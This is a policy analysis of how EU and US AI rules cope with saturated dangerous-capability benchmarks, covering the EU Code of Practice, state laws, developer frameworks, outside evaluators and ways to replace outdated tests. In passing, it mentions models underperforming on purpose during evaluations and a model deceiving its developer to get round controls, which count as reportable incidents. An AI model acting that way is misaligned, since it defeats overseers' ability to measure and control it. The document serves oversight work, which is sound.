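A process rule lets a developer replace a saturated benchmark without waiting for a legislature. But someone still has to notice that the test has stopped working and be willing to say so, and under most process rules that person works for the company that wants to release the model.

### The EU code of practice

The most detailed process rule for frontier AI is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. The chapter sets out how developers of models with "systemic risk" can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the Act another way.

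Signatories have to assess at least four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, Measure 3.2 calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. It gives question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations as examples and leaves the choice to the developer. Developers must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what the model can do, which is a sensible precaution against models with new combinations of capabilities.

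The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means whatever developers of such models accept as the best method at the time. The standard therefore rises as research improves, and companies cannot lower it by all agreeing to keep an old test. If every developer still used Cybench, the saturated set of hacking exercises, it might count as best practice, but it would not be at the forefront.

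A recital allows less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a risk. This exception makes sense for a weak model that fails even easy tasks. But Barnett and Thiergart argued that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so on their view the exception would never apply. A developer who reads "conclusively" more loosely could use the exception to justify an old rule-out test.

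Measure 4.1 covers what developers do with the results. For each of the four risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

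The requirement for an unreached tier is already causing difficulty. In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety framework. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must define a tier above Critical, unless it has already done so in the documents it gives European regulators. It also needs evidence that the model falls below that tier. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, cannot provide that evidence because the model beat the range every time.

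Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests. Results must be reproducible, accurate within the test setting, and a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside it. Evaluators must try at least as hard as a likely attacker to get results out of the model, and must reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose. They should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is longer than many outside testers have had.

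Developers also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they search early and find nobody suitable, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

### When a new model counts as similarly safe

A developer can claim this status separately for each risk. A model that has it for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model has it for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The developer must still assess the model before release, although it can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate. But it can do so without outside evaluators, the people most likely to notice that its tests no longer work.

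The developer first needs a "safe reference model". It must know this model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The model must also have either been through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, so it may never have gone through the Code's own assessment. OpenAI's o3, for example, came out in April 2025, before the Code, and scored about twice as high as expert virologists on VCT.

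Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "state-of-the-art, light-weight" benchmark. The developer may ignore minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
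3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

A saturated benchmark makes the second condition easy to meet, as with the comparison clause and the invented test T. If Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview as its reference model and Cybench as its only benchmark, every later model would meet the condition, because Claude Mythos Preview had already saturated Cybench.

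The rest of the appendix makes this hard to do in good faith. A benchmark that no longer separates leading models is hardly state of the art. The new model must also score no higher on every relevant benchmark, so a single unsaturated one could reveal the difference. Developers have to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error, which matters most when scores are near the maximum. If the developer knows from other work that the new model is better at hacking, the model fails the third condition whatever its benchmark scores.

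These protections still depend on the developer's judgment. The developer decides which benchmarks are relevant, and the third condition covers only differences that it knows about. The word "light-weight" also suggests quick question sets, which have saturated fastest. The developer has to justify its claim to the AI Office, so an official could reject a comparison based on Cybench, but only if they knew that Cybench was saturated. No outside evaluator would have tested the model.

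Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the last on a 100-point test, and the developer treats each gain as minor. If each model completes the full assessment and becomes the reference for the next, the tenth new model will score 20 points above the original, although no single comparison showed a material increase. The appendix does not expressly require the developer to compare new models with the original.

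Ties are less of a problem for another comparison in the Code. A developer does not have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model anyone can download, and a tie on a saturated test would not show that the developer's model was inferior. The similarly-safe rule would be stronger if it treated a tie near the maximum as no evidence.

### Four American states

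The American state laws leave much more to developers. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it strengthens protection for whistleblowers (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*). It sets no testing standards nearly as detailed as those in Appendix 3 of the European Code.

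New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), the auditors mainly check whether companies follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law requires.

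The Massachusetts Senate has passed a stronger provision. Independent evaluators would examine each leading developer's models at least once every 120 days for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The evaluators would not have to follow the developer's guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

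| Rule | Outside check on testing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No compulsory outside evaluation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside evaluation | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Annual audit, mainly of compliance | Enacted |
| Massachusetts provision | Evaluation of dangers every 120 days, plus an annual compliance review | Passed by the Senate only |

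The Massachusetts provision may never become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House version contains no rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still in talks on 3 December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they do not agree by the end of the session on 5 January, the bill fails. They have had this long only because new rules let lawmakers pass such bills after July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

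Congress could also make all four irrelevant. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What developers test when they can choose

A developer that chooses its own tests can choose ones that miss the danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to measure such gaps in testing, sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the European Code lists as sources of risk.

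The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, and chose five that seemed relevant to the Code. These covered general knowledge, common sense, difficult reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam as a newer, expert-written test. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three AI models' labels with the experts'. They then used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

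Only 31 questions tested hacking, 17 tested CBRN capabilities and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of a model's tendency to make things up. On average, these accounted for 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the results under the Code's four main risks and put coverage at 88.2 percent for harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent for CBRN, 0.8 percent for cyberattacks and 0.4 percent for loss of control. The 88.2 percent figure is very misleading because they added up categories that could contain the same question more than once, and most of the questions tested factual errors or bias. Only 642 tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

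The size of the collection is also less impressive than it looks. More than half of it, 115,700 questions, comes from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. That figure appears to include about 100,000 practice questions, since the test that evaluators normally use has about 14,000. The study's counts are also slightly inconsistent, with 104,640 questions on making things up in one table and 106,680 in another. Neither problem changes the finding that these benchmarks almost entirely omit the most dangerous capabilities.

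But the choice of benchmarks made that finding likely. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and included no test designed to measure dangerous capabilities, even though their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio. RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and RepliBench, which tests self-replication, already existed. Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to study what companies publicly use as evidence, and that many specialised evaluations are confidential. The point about confidentiality is only partly true, since by June 2025 Ho and Berg could review published biological evaluations from several companies.

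The study therefore shows that a developer could not satisfy the Code by running popular general benchmarks. It does not show that developers lacked tests for the worst risks or did not use them. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators look at several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming and monitoring of models in use, which is close to what the Code already requires.

#### Comparing one developer with another

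Even when developers choose good tests, their results can be hard to compare. OpenAI uses a written-answer version of ProtocolQA, and its scores are not comparable with scores from the multiple-choice version. Anthropic and OpenAI also sort models into different categories of biological risk, so a regulator who wanted to know which company's model was more dangerous would have to work out how those categories relate.

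The European Code partly solves this. Developers must give the AI Office all the results relevant to a risk, explain how they drew out the model's abilities, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This also makes it harder for a developer to run several tests and report only the most favourable result. But the public gets a summary at most, so independent researchers cannot make the same comparisons.

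#### What counts as state of the art

Developers and regulators can also reasonably disagree about which tests are at the forefront. In biology, a slow laboratory trial like Active Site's might be the most realistic method, but a developer could argue that a faster set of computational tasks is better for a new model.

AISI's Zero Energy is probably a more realistic cyber security test than any public benchmark, but it belongs to a government. A developer without access to it might rely on ExploitGym and say that this is the best test it can run. Courts are used to deciding what counts as reasonable care, but both tests may be out of date before a court can rule.

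This vagueness is one drawback of a standard that can rise without an amendment. It matters most in borderline cases and less when a test is clearly out of date. For example, no informed regulator should accept Cybench as state of the art for a frontier model in December 2026, even if nobody can say exactly which test should replace it.

### Rewriting the framework

When a test can no longer rule out danger, a company can add safeguards, find a better test, or change its policy on what the result means. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their policies.

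In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to keep only the High and Critical levels, dropping the "Medium" level that it had linked to SWE-bench Verified. It also removed persuasion from the tracked risks and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in its framework so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it adopted a new version of the framework, which dropped an earlier promise to hold back, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

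In 2026, Anthropic also changed the questions it asks about its models. On AI research, it went from asking whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher to asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In biology, it moved from CB-1 to CB-2.

Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. Once a company applies the safeguards for one level to all its best models, it can reasonably concentrate on the next level, and Measure 4.1 of the European Code effectively requires this. Asking whether AI has sped up research may also be more useful than asking whether a model could replace a junior employee. But the May 2025 change reduced the protection required at a level just as Anthropic was about to apply that level. Anthropic may have had good practical reasons, since insiders are very hard to guard against, but a rule that lets companies set their own requirements does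 little to prevent this kind of change.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and explain why. The state can punish a company for breaking its published commitments, but it has much less power over a company that openly replaces them with weaker ones. The European Code is stricter, because a revised framework must still be at least state of the art and the developer must justify accepting the remaining risk.

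### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can help because they have less reason than developers to keep a flattering test. But policymakers increasingly rely on people who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them" (CalMatters, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). An evaluator who depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to call that developer's tests worthless.

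The European Code deals with this by requiring that independent evaluators not depend financially on the developer. It is not obvious how much paid work would break that rule. A strict reading could exclude some of the most experienced testing companies, while a loose one could let in a company that earns most of its income from a single developer.

California is trying to regulate evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws could make evaluators more trustworthy, but they do not by themselves require frontier developers to submit to an evaluation.

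What the law tells evaluators to examine matters as much as who they are. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a certain virology benchmark before each release and to add safeguards if the model scores above 90 percent. The model scores 85 percent, and the company releases it without adding safeguards. An auditor who checks only whether the company kept its promise would have to approve the release, even if the other 15 percent of the questions were faulty and the model had effectively reached the maximum score. An evaluator who could choose the tests, as the Massachusetts provision seems to allow, might try harder tasks and find the danger.

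Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI warns that those evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic disagrees with other big technology companies and calls the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

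OpenAI's concern about delay is reasonable if companies have to wait for each evaluation before releasing a model. But as Ryan describes the provision, it sets an interval between reviews and does not let the state use the findings to halt development. In that case, a dangerous model could be in use for months before anyone outside the company finished examining it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 12 weeks apart, while 120 days is about 17 weeks, so a developer could release a model and replace it between two reviews.

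Outside evaluators face the same shortage of good tests as companies do, as AISI found with Zero Energy. An independent evaluator is more likely to admit that a test is saturated, but independence does not give it a better test.

Outside evaluators can also be limited in what they publish. Lawmakers could give every outside evaluator the right METR secured from Anthropic to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depend on the redacted material. The European Code already bars developers from retaliating against evaluators who test models after release and follow its conditions. It also normally lets developers delay publication of these evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days.

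### Disclosure and enforcement

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. The law's supporters do not expect it to settle which tests are good enough. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check what the companies say. This approach is called "trust but verify", a name that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

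AEI also defends compulsory transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies already report rising biological risks and attackers already use their models. The two arguments are compatible. Disclosure helps regulators find out when a test has failed, but someone then needs the authority to require a better test or stronger safeguards.

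Singer and colleagues partly accept this. They write that California needs to strengthen the system of people and organisations that evaluate models, and that SB 53 should not be the last step. They also point out that the state still has to decide how much detail company frameworks should contain. That choice matters a great deal for outdated tests, because if a framework commits a company only to using "appropriate evaluations", nobody can tell from it that the evaluations have saturated. Outsiders can at least object when the framework names each test and explains what a score would mean.

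Incident reports offer a check that does not depend on the developer's tests. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases of unauthorised access to a model's weights. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, other than in a test designed to provoke this. If a model passed its tests and then did this in ordinary use, the state would have evidence that the tests had missed something. Incident reports are the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road rather than in a laboratory. However, they are a poor substitute for tests of biological danger, because the first clear evidence might be an attack.

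Enforcement has barely begun. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Penalties under SB 53 are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. The Commission does not appear to have published any decision yet on whether a particular evaluation was good enough. Until it does, developers will have to guess how strictly it interprets "state of the art".

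California's government now thinks company-designed testing is not enough. In November 2026 the state released recommendations under which it would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down immediately. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. If lawmakers adopt the plan, state officials will have to decide how much of the testing to specify themselves.

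## Can a rule name tests and still keep up?

If California adopts the plan for state testing standards, its officials could name particular tests without writing them into a statute. There are several ways to combine the certainty of a named test with some freedom to replace it. They differ in who replaces an outdated test, how long that takes, and what developers must do in the meantime.

### The gap between two tests

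Suppose, for illustration, that a test named in a rule stays informative for 8 months after it takes legal effect, and that its replacement takes effect 18 months after that. The rule then has a working test for 8 of every 26 months, or 31 percent of the time. If officials first need 4 months to notice that the old test has stopped working, the share falls to 8 of every 30 months, or 27 percent.

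Preparing the replacement test early shortens the gap. The table uses the same invented figures, where the 18 months is the time needed to choose a replacement and give it legal force.

| Work on the successor starts | Months without a working test | Share of time with one |
|---|---|---|
| When the current test fails | 18 | 31% |
| When the current test takes effect | 10 | 44% |
| 6 months before the current test takes effect | 4 | 67% |
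| 10 months before the current test takes effect | 0 | 100% |

On the last schedule, officials would always have two or three successors in preparation at once.

Even this is optimistic, because models keep improving during the 18 months. If officials chose a test that was about to become useful for current models, it would saturate 10 months before it took effect, and the rule would never have a working test. Officials would instead have to choose a test that current models fail almost completely and guess when models will start to pass it.

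The European code of practice could help officials guess how hard the next test should be. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These forecasts could still be wrong, since even AISI misjudged how long Zero Energy would last.

### How gaps delay a warning

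Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled what happens when tests cover some levels of danger well and others badly. They put all dangers on one scale and gave the tests a detection rate at each level. The evaluator's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

The chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold is:

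chance of a miss = exp(−D)

Here D is the detection rate added up over every level between the threshold and the model's true level. More or better tests in that range make D larger and a miss less likely.

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a detection rate of about 0.5 at every level, D is 2.5 by the time models reach level 10, and the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is about 8 percent. If evaluators lack the resources to test properly above level 6 and the detection rate there drops to 0.1, D falls to 0.9 and the chance that nobody has noticed rises to about 41 percent. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, that chance exceeds 80 percent.

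Tests that detect the crossing may still detect it late. If models advance one level per period, the average delay is about 1.5 periods with a rate of 0.5 throughout, and half a period with four times that rate. If there are no tests around the threshold, evaluators can't detect the crossing until models reach the next level that has tests.

A law that names a single test leaves a gap once models reach the test's highest level, because the test can't show how far beyond that level they have gone.

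Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the frontier, their estimates fall further behind over time. If they test only around a distant threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may conclude they have plenty of time. Starting late also costs more, because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend.

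The percentages illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a single scale can rank all dangers and that tests never raise false alarms, and Bova and colleagues say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations from two testing groups but could not work out the detection rates. The general result is more robust, since a test can't give a warning about a level of ability it doesn't measure.

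### Europe's power to change its threshold

The European Commission can update part of the EU AI Act without new legislation. Under Article 51(3), it can adopt a "delegated act", a legal measure that fills in or changes details of an existing law. It can use one to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". Article 51 mentions benchmarks without naming any, so this wording appears to let the Commission name one.

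The European Commission's *Article 97*, the official online text of the provision on delegated acts, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
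4. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both confirm that they won't.

The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

These formal steps are fairly quick. If an update took only the three months allowed for objections, the rule in the illustration would have a working test for 8 of every 11 months, or 73 percent of the time. With the extension, that would fall to 57 percent. The Commission also needs time to consult and draft, and most of all to decide.

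As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used the power. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the original threshold, and there has been no public sign of a change since.

People have been asking for a change to the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models for well over a year. When the code of practice was published in July 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September. An internal list from February 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But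 Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to pass the threshold.

The Commission also faces a hard choice about which way to move the threshold. France and Germany want it higher, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The chairs had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the current threshold within a few years. But raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, if Kaplan's account of their training is right. The Commission could still designate such models individually. The chairs also suggested exploring thresholds based on capability, which would avoid this problem, but the tests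 used to measure capability could saturate.

A benchmark added under Article 51(3) would help decide which models have extra duties, but the choice of dangerous-capability evaluations would still come under the code.

### A precedent from computer exports

American export controls on powerful computers provide a longer record of whether officials can keep a technical threshold current. In the 1990s, the government measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a set speed to a group of countries that included China and Russia. Until August 2000, the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

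| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first update took almost four years, and by then ordinary business computers were approaching the limits. Presidents then raised the limits four more times in two and a half years.

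Congress slowed part of the process. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping machines above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and any increase in that level could take effect only 180 days after the president reported it to Congress. The notification level announced in July 1999 therefore took effect only in January 2000, and the president announced the next one on 1 February. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

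In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the controls ineffective for a more basic reason. They applied to individual computers, so a buyer could link many cheaper machines into a cluster that exceeded the limit, and raising the limit did not prevent this. In 2002 the office also criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, finding that the president's justification concentrated on how widely available such computers were and did not fully address the national-security questions that the law required.

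The government did not replace the measure until April 2006, more than five years after the auditors' first report. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts high-precision calculations and weights them by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialise in performing the same calculation on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The initial limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a machine with ordinary processors could perform 2.5 trillion operations per second before reaching it, but a vector machine only about 0.83 trillion. This made the controls stricter for specialised machines than for ones that buyers could easily assemble from common parts.

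So the American government could change a threshold within months, but took years to change the measure it applied to. Replacing a saturated AI benchmark is more like changing the measure, because officials have to agree on a new test and then decide which score should have legal consequences. A power to amend thresholds, like the one in Article 51(3), may therefore work better for a count of training operations than for a capability test.

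Export controls on computers were partly meant to preserve a military advantage, so there was less reason to restrict a computer once rivals could buy a similar one elsewhere. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, so an AI threshold that rises with the market could exempt models that are still dangerous.

### A fixed goal with changing guidance

Legislators could avoid amending thresholds by putting only the required outcome in the statute. The law might require that a model not significantly help anyone build a biological weapon, and an agency would publish a list of the tests it currently accepts as evidence. When a test stopped working, the agency would update the list. Developers would know which tests to run, and legislators would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

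The chairs of the European code wanted the AI Office to supplement it with continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. Under the code's terms, companies are to interpret it in line with such guidance, so the AI Office could announce, without amending the code, that a saturated benchmark like Cybench no longer counts as state of the art.

The European Commission has started to publish material on how to apply the code, though some of it concerns people rather than tests. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who within a company should be responsible for managing risks. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

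Guidance that lists tests can also go out of date, and how much that matters depends on its legal force. An outdated list does the same harm as an outdated statute if following it protects developers from penalties. If developers can ignore the list, it does little to stop them from choosing tests that make their models look safer.

Technical standards have more legal force than guidance but take longer to produce. A company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, but following the code of practice doesn't create that presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records how slowly these standards have arrived. The Commission requested a set for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after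 the request. During that time, researchers published all three of the main biology question sets, and models began to outscore human experts on most of them. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points to a different weakness: the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms companies still partly define. She proposes a public classification of the choices companies make, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Companies would have to disclose these choices but could still make them as they liked. That would help officials notice when a company relies on an outdated test, although they would still need the power and expertise to ask for a better one.

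### Reviews on a schedule

Lawmakers can also require someone to check the rule at fixed intervals. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. These definitions determine who has to comply, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to make them. The review doesn't cover which tests companies use, because SB 53 leaves that choice to them.

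The European chairs suggested reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. That is reasonable for the general parts of the code, since companies need some stability, but it would be too slow for a list of tests. If a test lasts 8 months and each review replaces it immediately, a two-year cycle provides a working test a third of the time, and an annual cycle two thirds of the time. Only something like the six-monthly updates proposed in the Joint Research Centre study would replace the test before it failed.

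A review can also take place without anyone acting on it. The first review under SB 53 will be a small test of whether that happens, because California defines a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 operations, which many leading models no longer reach.

Someone also has to watch for tests that stop working between reviews. In 2025 the chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office, and they asked for a dedicated unit. The European Commission has since appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, whose subjects include evaluation methods and the classification of models, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel seems well placed to say when a test has stopped working, but its role is only advisory.

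### Tests that a government keeps to itself

A government body that owns its tests can replace one without asking a legislature or a standards committee. AISI does this with its cyber ranges, and the American classified process presumably allows it too. Keeping the questions private also makes contamination less likely and makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

The European Commission could do the same. Since August 2026 it has been able to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models and request corrective measures. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" (the European Commission's *Call for participants*).

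The main constraint is staff. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. A year earlier, the chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring to compete with AISI. Zero Energy took five months to build and covers only one kind of risk. An agency that needed a new test of that size every eight months would spend more than half its time building tests, and it would need additional time to test models and work on biology.

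Keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation, as AISI's ranges showed, and it stops outsiders from checking the test for faults. A developer that had to delay a product because of a test it had never seen could also reasonably demand an explanation. Even if the agency published its criteria, as De Mooy suggests for the American process, the developer would have to trust the agency's grading.

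### Expiry

An expiry clause automatically removes a test's legal effect once leading models pass a set score, so nobody would have to persuade a busy legislature that the test had failed. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed one version, a rule for dropping benchmarks when scores are near the maximum. Few binding AI rules name capability tests, so there is little evidence of how well such clauses work.

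The score that triggers a clause is hard to choose because even a perfect model can't reach the maximum if some questions are faulty. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested that the highest fair score was about 84 percent, so a clause triggered at 95 percent might never have taken effect without contamination.

A clause based on saturation would also take effect too late for rule-out tests. VCT, the virology test, is not saturated, but it can no longer rule out danger because frontier models already match human experts on it. For these tests, the clause should apply when leading models reach the score below which the law treats a model as safe. After that, officials could still use the test to track progress, but not to exempt a new frontier model from safeguards.

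A developer that wanted to keep an old test in force could try to manipulate the trigger by withholding its best results. The regulator would therefore need to run the test itself or have an independent body do so.

Most importantly, the law has to specify what happens once a test goes out of date. If the duty to add safeguards ends along with the test, the rule becomes weakest when models have become more capable. In the illustration with an 18-month delay, developers would have no such duty for 69 percent of the time.

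### Treating a model as dangerous by default

The alternative is to keep the duty in force until someone shows that a model doesn't need the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did much the same voluntarily with their biological safeguards in 2025. A law could require the same of every frontier developer. The European code recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely, but it doesn't class a model as dangerous whenever the tests are inconclusive.

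This default would work well with an expiry clause. Once a test expired, each frontier model would need safeguards until the regulator approved a replacement and the model scored low enough on it. Delays would burden developers rather than the public, which would give companies a reason to fund better tests. But they would also have a reason to fund easy ways to appear safe, so the regulator, or evaluators independent of the companies, would have to approve each new test.

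The default would impose safeguards on some models that don't need them. In the earlier example, it would require safeguards for all 100 models instead of 27, to cover the one dangerous model that a working test missed. The law could reduce the number of unnecessary safeguards by limiting the default to the most advanced models and to a few severe harms.

The burden also depends heavily on what the safeguards are. Filters on dangerous biology inconvenience some legitimate researchers, who can apply for wider access. A ban on release would be much harder to justify on the basis of an inconclusive test. Companies that publish their models' weights would bear the heaviest burden, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters. For them, a duty to maintain safeguards could amount to a ban on publishing weights.

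A rule that requires safeguards by default also needs a way to lift them. If every new model passes the available tests, developers can never show that the safeguards are unnecessary, and a temporary precaution becomes permanent. The regulator could accept other evidence, such as an uplift study in which people with the model did no better than people without it. But the Active Site trial took more than a year and still could not exclude a moderate effect, so the developer of even a harmless model might wait a long time for an exemption.
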